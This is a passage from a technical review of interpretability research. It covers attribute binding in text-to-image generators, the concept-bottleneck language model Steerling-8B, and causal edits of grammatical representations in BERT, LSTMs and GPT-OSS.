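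SynGen still helped on Sana, but its gain for colour fell from 0.34 to 0.12. Sana without any correction scored nearly as high as Stable Diffusion with SynGen. The text encoder is a likely reason, but other differences in Sana's architecture could also explain this. On Sana, CCG Diffusion's lead over SynGen for colour and texture was not statistically significant. Its clearest advantage is in position ("to the left of", "on top of"), for which SynGen has no loss function.

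CCG Diffusion finds adjective-noun pairs using combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word has a category that specifies what it combines with. An adjective has the category N/N, so it combines with a noun on its right to form a larger noun. The method then adjusts the latent with losses much like SynGen's. It also rewrites the prompt. For "a blue banana and a green vase", it adds two short phrases to the start that place the banana on the left and the vase on the right. Another loss keeps each object on its own side.

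Yamaki and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Removing the added text lowered the colour score by 0.021 on Stable Diffusion and by 0.065 on Sana. Removing the loss for the two sides lowered it by 0.030 on Stable Diffusion and by an insignificant 0.006 on Sana. Changing the words therefore helped more on Sana, which has the stronger encoder, while steering the attention helped less.

*CoBind*, by Chen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026), changes the timing of the corrections instead. They argue that a diffusion model settles the positions of objects first, their attributes next and fine detail last. CoBind therefore concentrates on layout for the first 30% of the steps and on attributes until 70%, then makes no further corrections. It also weakens each correction once the maps satisfy it. Their tables show a large lead over SynGen, but they write that the exact improvements "will be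 added after the experiments are completed". The figures may be placeholders, so there is no good evidence yet that CoBind is better.

Chen, Caldwell and colleagues expect their method to work poorly on "a red dog and a blue dog", because the maps for the two dogs may merge. Rassin and colleagues had found that repeating a noun, as in "a sliced tomato and a skewered tomato", did not substantially lower scores, but repeating an adjective lowered them for every method they tested.

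### Where current generators stand

The best generators now get most bindings right without a parser. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and used a vision-language model to answer them. On prompts that involve attribute binding, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 each scored 0.97 out of 1, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 0.95. GLM-Image, whose weights are public, scored 0.87. The checklists cover everything in the prompt, including style and setting, so the scores for binding alone could be higher or lower.

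Errors persist when a prompt includes many objects. When asked for five mariachi musicians with five different instruments, GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5 gave some players the wrong instrument or none. *SANEval* (2026) also lists attributes on multiple objects among the tasks that remain hard for generators. Errors can occur even with one object. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) reports that when Nano Banana Pro was asked to draw the pyramids of Giza with a paisley pattern, it covered the whole image with the pattern.

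High scores on GenEval, a popular older test that includes colour binding, are weak evidence of how well a generator handles these cases. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed in *GenEval 2* that the older test's automatic judge has not kept up with newer generators, and *EPIC* (2026) describes the older test as substantially saturated.

Rewording the prompt can still help a current generator a great deal. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), a harder test covering symbols, physics and counterfactual scenes, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. Most of those tasks involve more than binding, but the result fits the pattern Yamaki and colleagues found with Sana.

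### What the maps explain

SynGen's results are evidence that cross-attention maps affect which object gets which colour. The evidence is a little indirect, because SynGen changes the latent until the maps match the parse, and the altered latent may affect the image in other ways. Earlier work that Rassin and colleagues cite showed that cross-attention determines where objects appear, so the maps are unlikely to be a by-product. A more direct test would swap the maps for "pink" and "brown" in "a pink clock and a brown chair", leave the latent unchanged, and check whether the colours swapped.

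Reading the maps without changing them is less informative. In *ATLAS*, Shahabadi, Namazi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) used Infinity, a generator that builds an image from coarse grids to fine ones instead of removing noise. They made three images for each prompt and computed SynGen's loss partway through. They then compared the images in pairs to check whether the one with the lower loss was also the one that a vision-language model later judged a better match for the prompt.

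For colour, it was the better match 62.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. A second generator, Switti, gave 63.2%. But Shahabadi and colleagues had first used separate prompts to choose which loss to use and which layers to read. With all 32 of Infinity's layers instead of the first eight, the figure was 53.1%. Picking the best of three images succeeded 47.8% of the time, against 41.5% for a random pick, but the difference was within the margin of error. A tidy map is therefore only weak evidence that the colours will be correct.

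ATLAS starts several images and uses this weak signal to drop those with poor maps early. With eight starting images, this raised Infinity's colour score from 0.749 to 0.765, compared with 0.751 when dropping images at random. It also took about half as long as finishing all eight.

A map can mislead partly because it shows where a word has influence but not what the word contributes. CLIP processes text from left to right, so its vector for "flamingo" can contain information about the earlier words "pink" and "yellow". A region that draws only on "flamingo" may therefore receive information about both colors.

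Image generators also learn which colours objects usually have. Most sunflowers are yellow and most flamingos are pink, so the swapped colours in the opening example could come from these learned associations as easily as from attaching the adjectives to the wrong nouns. Liang and colleagues attribute a similar error to such associations, after GPT-Image-2 drew a yellow-green tennis ball when the prompt asked for a white one. But that prompt also asked for "yellow felt fibers", so we can't tell from the image alone which explanation is correct.

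SynGen also depends on its parser. If the parser finds no modifiers, the generator behaves like ordinary Stable Diffusion. If it attaches an adjective to the wrong noun, the loss pulls their maps together just as hard as it would for a correct pair. Chen, Caldwell and colleagues point out that this makes a wrong link more harmful than a missing one, because it pushes the image away from the prompt. The maps would then match an incorrect parse, and the image might well be wrong too.

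Some sentences have more than one correct parse. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child could have the telescope, but a parser returns only one analysis, and SynGen would follow it. CCG Diffusion lets the user choose by setting the category of "with". Depending on the choice, it rewords the prompt as "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" or "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl", and uses a loss to pull the telescope towards the intended child.

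Yamaki and colleagues tested this on 74 ambiguous prompts, with GPT-6 Astra judging the images. On Sana, 82.7% of the images showed the intended reading, compared with 64.1% for the original wording. Removing the rewording lowered the rate by 18 points, while removing the loss on the attention maps lowered it by 0.9 points, which was not significant. For Sana, nearly all of the control over which reading appeared came from the wording of the prompt.

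## A language model whose outputs pass through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of named concepts that a model's predictions must pass through. It lets a person see which concepts raised or lowered a prediction and by how much, which an attention map does not show. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) published the technical account in August, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, so the results are the company's own.

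### From classification to text

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, for classification. In a network of this type that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the first part might score concepts such as "praises the acting" and "calls the plot slow", and the second part would receive only those scores. If the second part is linear, the sentiment score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. With concept scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −3, praise for the acting adds 1.8 and the slow plot subtracts 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Training uses one loss for the concept scores and another for the final classification, so it needs labels for both.

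A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and no list of named concepts could cover everything that choice depends on. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues adapted the bottleneck to models that generate data by adding a second set of concepts, which the network learns without labels. Steerling-8B has both kinds, with 33,732 *known* concepts that Guide Labs named before training and 101,196 *discovered* ones.

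### How the model scores a token

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, like Stable Diffusion, but it removes blanks instead of noise. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats until none are left. At each step, 32 Transformer layers compute a vector h for every position. An ordinary model would compare h directly with a vector for each token in its vocabulary to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

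h = k̂ + û + ε

Each known concept has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1. Multiplying each vector by its activation and adding the results gives k̂. The discovered concepts give û in the same way, and ε is whatever is left over. If W is the vector for a token, then

score = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W,

where the dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding. Since k̂ is itself a sum, the contribution of a single concept is its activation times the product of its vector with W.

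The following numbers are invented. Suppose the vectors have two entries instead of 4,096, h is (2, 1), and the model is choosing between "tenant", with W = (2, 1), and "player", with W = (−0.5, 2):

| Part of h | Vector | Score for "tenant" | Score for "player" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenancy law (known), 0.8 × (2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| formal tone (known), 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
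| British spelling (discovered), 0.4 × (0.5, 1) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| remainder | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| total | (2, 1) | 5.0 | 1.0 |

If these were the only two tokens, "tenant" would have a probability of 98%. Without the tenancy concept, both would score 1.8 and each would have a probability of 50%.

The parts always add up exactly because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. Random concept vectors would add up too, with a different remainder. The important quantity is the concepts' share of the score, which Madsen and colleagues measure by ignoring the signs and dividing the concepts' part by the whole. In the example, the known concepts contribute 3.7, the discovered ones 0.8 and the remainder 0.5, so the concepts' share is 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. For Steerling-8B, this share averaged 87.6% before instruction tuning (the training that turns a model into an assistant)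 and 89.3% after.

The 90% share pools the named concepts with the discovered ones, so it doesn't show how much of the output the 33,732 named concepts account for. The share would still be 90% if the discovered concepts had contributed 3.7 and the named ones 0.8.

In February, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reported that deleting the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In the August paper, Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without any remainder, and it scored about 0.31 instead of 0.36 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. They therefore kept the remainder, but deleted part of it at random during training so that the model would not depend on it. That may be why deleting it from the finished model had little effect.

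The decomposition also covers only the last step of the computation. The 32 layers that produce h are as hard to interpret as those in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

Guide Labs also offers to trace each output to the prompt and to the training data. The training-data trace searches for training passages similar to the output. The release post refers to the training data that "drove the output", but the paper explicitly makes no claim about whether those passages influenced it.

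### Where the names come from

Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for a language model's training text, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas. The system cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model, Mistral Small, then tagged each passage with its topic, purpose, tone and minor details, which produced about 14 million different tags.

Atlas grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 that were incoherent, used Mistral Small to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Guide Labs added short lists of concepts for tone, references to demographic groups, and AI alignment. It then trained a small model to assign the concepts to passages and ran that model over the whole training collection of about 11 billion passages.

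The small model's labels are noisy. A language model rated them on new passages from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), and the average was 2.94, just under 3 (moderately present). A label counted as a success if it scored 2 or higher, although 2 means only a weak or tangential connection.

People also checked the names. For 100 concepts, nine annotators looked at the words most typical of passages with that label, without seeing the name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent list in 17%. Eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts. This is good evidence that the names suit the words, but the tests don't show whether the model uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

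### Training the concepts

The training loss has four parts, to which Madsen and colleagues gave equal weight:

- The language loss is the usual one, applied to the tokens that belong in the blanks.
- The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss is high when the discovered concepts fail to account for what the labelled concepts leave out of h.
- The independence loss is high when the known and discovered parts rise and fall together, which suggests that they carry the same information.

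Each concept label applies to a whole passage and doesn't mark which word expresses the concept. The concept loss therefore combines the activations at the passage's blanks into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If the activations at three blanks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the concept is labeled as present, its loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. A single activation near 1 at any blank is enough to bring this loss close to zero.

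The model predicts concepts poorly early in training, so Madsen and colleagues at first always replaced the activations of known concepts with the true labels before computing the output. They lowered the replacement rate to half during the main phase of training and to zero during a shorter second phase. In the second phase, they also limited each position to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest discovered ones, so that a person would have at most 160 contributions to read per position.

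### Topics and linguistic concepts

Most of the known concepts are topics. Science accounts for 38% of the list, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Typical names are "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" and "Genetic alteration methodologies". About 80 labels describe tone, which is closer to language, but none of the lists was built around grammar.

The clearest linguistic concepts are ones the model found by itself. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, words meaning "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, and typos. To name a concept, the researchers multiply its vector by every token's vector and look at the tokens with the highest scores. If these are words like "colour" and "honour", the concept is British spelling.

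The concept for "you" across languages is the closest to a grammatical category, since it amounts to the second person. The others concern how words are written. The naming method favours such concepts because it can only identify concepts that show up as a list of tokens. A concept for "subject of the sentence" would be hard to find this way because almost any noun can be a subject.

The discovered concepts also scored lower on the company's measure of coherence, mostly around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known concepts. However, a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp.

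### Raising and suppressing a concept

Madsen and colleagues strengthen a concept while the model writes by adding the concept's vector to the model's vector at every blank, in each layer from a certain point onwards. They first scale the concept's vector to length 1 and multiply it by a strength, which they set separately for each concept so that the largest boost to any token is the same for every concept.

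Suppressing a concept needs more care, because subtracting it can also raise other words. In the invented example, subtracting the tenancy concept lowers "tenant" from 5.0 to 1.8 but raises "player" from 1.0 to 1.8, because the concept had been lowering it. In the real model, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing similarly promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers therefore subtract only from tokens that the concept favours. In the example, "player" then stays at 1.0, and "tenant" has a probability of 69%. They also push the earlier layers' vectors away from the concept.

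Nguyen (2026) gave an early demonstration in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, also for Guide Labs. The model continued the prompt "Things to know before you start" with advice on installing computer games, and Nguyen then steered it towards five other subjects using the same prompt. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised a language model's rating of how strongly the text expressed the concept from 0.015 to 0.783, but lowered its rating of text quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

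The August paper used a different procedure with 72 concepts and added a comparison with prompting, in which the concept's name and description simply go into the prompt. Both ratings run from 0 to 2, and the last column is their harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low:

| Stage of training and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| first phase, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
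| first phase, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| first phase, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| second phase, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. After the first phase, less frequent concepts responded poorly to steering, and roughly a third never activated at any strength. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model could not respond to injected concepts because its training had never included any.

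In the second phase, they trained the model to respond to concepts injected at words known to express them. One loss penalized failing to activate the concept, and another penalized giving too little probability to its typical words. In a matched pair of shorter runs, this training raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark scores nearly unchanged. The finished model still scored slightly lower with steering than the earlier model did with an ordinary prompt.

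### Capability and scale

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. These are the average benchmark scores:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
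| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The company describes the base model as within about 10% of these models on average, which is roughly right, since it scores 11% below their mean. After instruction tuning, the gap is 26%. The models in the table are themselves well behind the best of 2026. Because they also differ from Steerling-8B in data and design, the scores can't show how much the bottleneck itself lowers performance.

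Madsen and colleagues addressed that question with a set of smaller experiments. They trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, and measured how quickly the loss fell as computation grew. They conclude that the module shifts the trend by a small, fixed amount. The loss actually fell slightly faster with the module, but they attribute this partly to the module handicapping the smallest models. The concept list is the same length in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest and only 4% in Steerling-8B.

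The company says the results hold "across three orders of magnitude of compute". The training budgets in the experiments with concepts span a factor of about 31, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of them. The trend from these experiments predicted its loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. But this is only one model, and there is no model of the same size without concepts to compare it with.

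The company also makes the more surprising claim that larger models are easier to interpret. In the small experiments, all four of its measures improved with more computation: accuracy on the labels, independence of known and discovered concepts, the concepts' share of the score, and *alignment*, a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the tokens a concept makes more likely match its name.

Extrapolating from the small models to Steerling-8B gave less consistent results. Alignment was 3.77, close to the 3.87 predicted from computation alone. For the independence loss, where lower is better, the same method predicted 2.16 and the model achieved 1.55, which the paper presents as better than expected. A second method, which treats model size and amount of text separately and fits the small models better, predicted 0.62, so the model did worse than that method predicted. The loss rose to 2.86 after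 instruction tuning. The small models do show a trend, but it doesn't yet reliably predict how cleanly a large model will separate its concepts.

### Who sued whom

The known part of h is a weighted sum of concept vectors, much like the plain sum that can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". The prompt "The landlord sued the tenant, so the defendant was the" should end with "tenant", and "The tenant sued the landlord, so the defendant was the" should end with "landlord". Yet both prompts are about tenancy law and would get the same passage-level label.

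No single concept can produce both answers. A concept's contribution to the difference between the scores for "tenant" and "landlord" is its activation times a fixed number. Since activations are never negative, a concept that favours "tenant" in one prompt may favour it less strongly in the other, but it can't favour "landlord". The answer can change only if the mixture changes, through other known concepts, the discovered concepts or the remainder.

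The model may still answer both prompts correctly. Attention in the earlier layers can compute who sued whom, and the result reaches the bottleneck as a preference for one word. A person reading the contributions would learn which concepts favoured "tenant", but not that the tenant was being sued.

A concept could stand for a binding, such as "lawsuits against tenants", as in the scheme with a separate code for every pairing. Some of the 101,196 discovered concepts may work this way, but none of the company's four measures would detect it.

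An interchange intervention could show which part of the representation carries the binding. One would run the model on both prompts and copy only the known part k̂ from one run into the other at the blank, leaving the discovered part and the remainder unchanged. If the answer changed from "tenant" to "landlord", the named concepts carried the binding. If it didn't, repeating the swap with each of the other two parts would show where the information was.

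### Leakage, and labels that may not drive the answer

*Leakage* occurs when a concept's activation carries information that its label doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The computed contribution would still be correct, but a reader who saw only the word "sports" would misunderstand it. Activations can easily hold extra information because they are graded. A network could use 0.91 for one kind of sports passage and 0.93 for another, and both would count as "present".

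The company's main defence against hidden messages is to replace activations with true labels during training, since a label of 0 or 1 can't carry extra information. In an experiment on a smaller model, keeping the replacement rate at half gave an alignment rating of about 3.7, while letting it fall to zero gave about 2.6, with no difference in capability. So the concept vectors matched their names less closely when the labels were phased out.

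This is indirect evidence about leakage, because alignment measures which words a concept's vector promotes, not what its activation encodes. Steerling-8B also finished its training with no replacement, and its alignment held steady at around 3.8. That is reassuring about the vectors but does not test the activations. A direct test would be to train a probe to predict, for example, gender from the sports concept's activation.

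A second objection comes from a short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, whose self-described "bearish" author argues that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect on the model's decisions". TreeReg's penalty raises the same worry. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues found that training their digit network jointly with a probe did not make the network use what the probe read.

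The objection as worded does not account for the linear path. Steerling-8B's concepts do affect its outputs, because their vectors are part of the sum that produces every score, and the steering results confirm that altering the concepts changes the text. The objection is stronger when applied to the earlier layers. Suppose those layers select "tenant" because the sentence matches a phrase memorised in training. The final vector must then favour "tenant", and a large tenancy activation is an easy way to do this. The report that tenancy law contributed 3.2 would be true, but the memorised phrase would be the reason for the choice.

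Steering shows what happens when someone adds a concept that the model was trained to respond to, but not why that concept was active in an ordinary sentence. A better test would be to change the activations of known concepts one at a time on ordinary text, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the output changes as the concepts' names suggest. An outside study that compared Steerling-8B with post-hoc tools on medical cases is relevant to the wider comparison of the two approaches.

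### Bottlenecks without names, and a place reserved for one concept

Steerling-8B uses named concepts, but only at the last step. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) instead put a bottleneck in every layer, before the sublayer that processes each token separately after attention. That sublayer receives only a few active features from a very large set. The features have no preset names, so people have to work out afterwards what each one means.

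Storing a set that large would normally take too much memory, so the network computes most feature directions from their index numbers. Every entry in a direction has the same size, and its sign is positive if certain binary digits of the index contain an even number of ones and negative if they contain an odd number. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. An entry that depends on the first and third digits is positive because those digits contain two ones, and an entry that depends on the first two is negative because they contain one. This rule guarantees that any two features are nearly at right angles, so they interfere little.

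Mack and colleagues estimate that training such a model takes 8 to 14 times the usual compute. One with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached with 3 billion tokens, and each token took 1.2 times as long to process.

In return, changing the model's answer on three tasks took fewer feature edits than with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a trained model's vectors as sums of a few learned directions. The advantage was smallest on the task closest to binding, where the model must work out which of two people received something. The researchers suggest this is because the task depends mainly on attention, which their bottleneck doesn't cover. The bottleneck's features were harder to name automatically than the autoencoder's, so making features part of the computation did not by itself make them match human categories.

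Another approach reserves part of the representation for one concept and leaves the rest of the network free. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tested this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using tiny networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They chose the first number to represent red and added the loss 1 − z·v for a few labelled examples (about 83 out of 96,064), where z is the compressed vector, scaled to length 1, and v is the direction (1, 0, 0, 0). The loss is zero when z and v point the same way, so training pulls reds towards v.

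Subtracting that direction while the network ran raised the error on red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other tested colours intact. Permanently deleting the weights for the first number also removed red, but it ruined cyan because the network had come to use the same number for cyan. The researchers then trained networks with additional losses that pushed all colours away from red's place, while the labelled reds were still pulled toward it. In these networks, deleting the weights raised the error on red to 0.34 and did not raise the error on cyan.

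These are the best of 60 training runs, on a problem far simpler than language. But deleting cyan directly demonstrates leakage, and it suggests a check for any model with named concepts. If deleting "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" from a language model also damaged its writing about something unrelated, the name would not fully describe the concept.

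## Editing grammar inside trained language models

Fraser and Wielopolski could delete red cleanly because they had reserved a place for it before training. An ordinary language model has no such place for grammatical information, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model uses it must first find it and then change it. If the model's answers shift in the way English grammar predicts, the answers depended on that information.

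### Flipping the edge of a relative clause

In "The skater the officers love is happy", the words "the officers love" form a *relative clause*, a clause that modifies a noun. The main verb must be "is" to agree with "skater", although "officers" is closer. A noun like "officers", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an *attractor*. A model predicting the main verb would choose "are" if it wrongly placed that verb inside the relative clause.

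Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested whether BERT uses the boundary of a relative clause when predicting a verb. They blanked out the verb and used a method they call AlterRep to edit BERT's vector for the blank, marking it either as inside the clause or more strongly as outside it. They then compared BERT's probabilities for "is" and "are".

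The researchers first find where the vectors encode the boundary. They train a linear classifier to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them, and its weights define a direction w in the space of vectors. For a vector h, w·h is positive if the classifier places the word inside and negative if it places it outside. The researchers then remove that direction from all the vectors, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until they have eight directions at right angles to one another.

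The training sentences came in pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". "Book" is inside a relative clause only in the first, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by memorising words. Every verb was in the past tense, so the directions couldn't pick up visible differences between singular and plural verb forms.

The second step splits h into a part along each of the eight directions and a remainder:

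h = remainder + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₈

The researchers leave the remainder unchanged. They make the "inside" version by reversing every part that points to the outside, and the "outside" version by reversing every part that points to the inside. In both versions, they also multiply all eight parts by 4 to strengthen the edit. For example, with a single direction, (1, 0), and the vector (−0.5, 2), the first number marks the word as outside. Reversing that number and multiplying it by 4 gives the "inside" version, (2, 2), while multiplying it by 4 without reversing it gives the "outside" version, (−2, 2).

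Earlier work erased features by keeping only the remainder, which is (0, 2) here. Erasure can show that a model needs some information, but not that it uses it correctly. Flipping is a stricter test because grammar predicts opposite effects for the two versions.

Ravfogel and colleagues measured the probability of error, the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". For sentences with attractors, it was about 8% before any edit. The "inside" version raised it most at layer 7 of 12, by 14 points. The "outside" version lowered it by no more than 2 points, within the margin of error, but BERT had little room to improve. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, it lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points.

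The controls support the grammatical reading. In "The skater that the officer loves is happy", both nouns are singular, so a mistake about the boundary shouldn't matter. The edits made no significant difference there or in sentences without a relative clause. Flipping eight random directions had very small effects that didn't fit the predictions. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT represents them all in a partly shared way.

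Classifiers could detect the boundary accurately at every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8. Probing alone would have given no reason to single out those layers. The lack of an effect elsewhere is weaker evidence, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, because later layers are not linear and may use the information in a form that these edits don't change.

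Even with the strongest edit, the probability of error was only about 22%, so BERT still usually favored the right verb. That isn't surprising, since the edit changed one vector at one layer and the model could still use the unedited vectors of the other words. The middle layers of a 24-layer BERT behaved similarly. In smaller versions, random directions had larger effects, and in a two-layer version, neither layer matched the predictions.

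### Correcting a number signal

AlterRep mostly made a good model worse, but in the earlier *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used an edit to improve a weaker model. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its memory at every word. They trained probes to predict from its internal state whether the coming verb should be singular or plural.

When the network went on to choose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that much of the problem lay in how the network first stored the subject's grammatical number. They therefore paused the network after the subject, measured the error in the probe's prediction, and adjusted the network's state slightly to reduce it. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

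For a test sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the edit, and gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability afterward. The edit raised accuracy on ordinary sentences from 78.1% to 85.4%, removing a third of the errors. On grammatical nonsense, made by replacing the content words with random ones of the same kind, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 75.6%, removing a sixth of the errors. The edit's effect on the network's state lasted through the following words and grew in places.

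This experiment tests where errors begin. It is not a way to correct a model in use, because the researchers had to supply the right answer. It shows that the direction the probe found affects the verb. A push in a random direction would have been a useful control, and AlterRep later included one.

### Fitting a formula to a model's vectors

Both edits change a feature with two values. Moving an adjective from one noun to another is harder, because the researcher needs to know how the model encodes "polite" as a modifier of the subject and how it encodes "polite" as a modifier of the object. McCoy and colleagues obtain both from a method called DISCOVER, which fits a tensor product, the sum of filler-and-role grids, to a trained model's vectors:

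E ≈ W (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

E is the model's vector for some text. The researchers decide which fillers and roles the text contains. Training then finds a vector for each filler and each role, plus the W and b that bring the formula's output as close as possible to E. W is a table of weights that converts the grid into a vector the same length as E, and b is a fixed vector added to every result. Because W can stretch and rotate the grid, the formula can fit vectors whose entries have no obvious meaning.

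To test the fit, the researchers put the formula's output in place of the model's own vector and let the model finish the task. They first tried this on small networks that reverse lists of letters, with several guesses about the roles. For the list Q M Z C, the letter M gets these roles:

| Guess | Role of M |
|---|---|
| position from the left | second |
| position from the right | third from last |
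| position from both ends | second, and third from last |
| neighbours | between Q and Z |
| no structure | present |

With positions counted from both ends, at least 99.98% of the answers stayed correct in each of ten networks. Positions counted from the right did nearly as well, while positions counted from the left did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. "No structure" failed, as it should, but it worked reasonably well in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

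These failures matter because, as Sutter and colleagues showed, a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm appear to fit a network. DISCOVER's formula is much more restricted, and extra roles alone don't produce a good fit. The neighbours guess had 729 roles and the guess based on both ends only 21, yet the neighbours guess did worse on every task that depended on letter order.

McCoy and colleagues then turned to GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They gave it arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three grammar tasks: turning active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into questions. They replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers for every token from the start of the new problem onwards, leaving only those for the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged.

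The best roles assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all the ones before it. Each role combined the position of the stored word with the position of the token whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "helped" would contain "spy" with the role "subject noun, stored at the verb". The model did almost as well with the formula's vectors as with its own, and the largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Roles that assumed each vector contains only its own token did worse, so a word's vector appears to carry structured information about other words.

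### Moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model responds to each part of its vectors, which a good fit to the whole vectors doesn't show. They used *constituent surgery*, a method some of them had introduced in 2020. It subtracts the formula's code for one role-filler pair from the model's vector and adds the code for another.

Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To make the polite people the economists, the edit subtracts W(polite ⊗ object adjective) and adds W(polite ⊗ subject adjective). Suppose "polite" has the vector (1, 2), the object-adjective role is (0.6, 0.8) and the subject-adjective role is (0.8, −0.6). These numbers are invented and, for simplicity, treat the sentence as if one vector held all of it:

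| Code | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| polite ⊗ object adjective (subtract) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| polite ⊗ subject adjective (add) | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| total change | (0.2, −1.4) | (0.4, −2.8) |

The total is "polite" multiplied by the difference between the two roles. All four cells change, so no single number has to represent the position of "polite". The edit leaves the codes for "economists", "stopped" and "tourists" in the sum unchanged.

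In GPT-OSS the same information is spread over many vectors. Under the roles that fitted best, the two sentences differ in these ways:

| Vector at | Remove | Add |
|---|---|---|
| economists | nothing | polite as the subject's adjective |
| stopped | nothing | polite as the subject's adjective |
| the (before "tourists") | nothing | polite as the subject's adjective |
| tourists | polite as the object's adjective | polite as the subject's adjective |
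| full stop | polite as the object's adjective | polite as the subject's adjective |

The role also includes the position of the token where the vector sits, so the code for "polite" differs slightly in each row. The vector at "polite" must be changed the most, because its position is half of every role inside it. McCoy and colleagues edited every vector that their analysis marked for a change, at every layer.

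The written prompt still has "polite" before "tourists", but if the model relies on these codes, it should behave as though the prompt were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". If asked for the present tense, it should output "The polite economists stop the tourists."

Across the six tasks, they tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the mean accuracy was 0.903. These are some of the results:

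| Task | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | change a number, as from −2 + 3 × −4 to −2 + 8 × −4 | 0.978 |
| arithmetic | swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Python | change an item in a list | 0.99 |
| Python | change how often a function repeats a list | 1.00 |
| Python | call the other function | 0.95 |
| Python | use the other list | 0.96 |
| Python | move a letter from one list to the other | 0.950 |
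| present tense | move an adjective | 0.980 |
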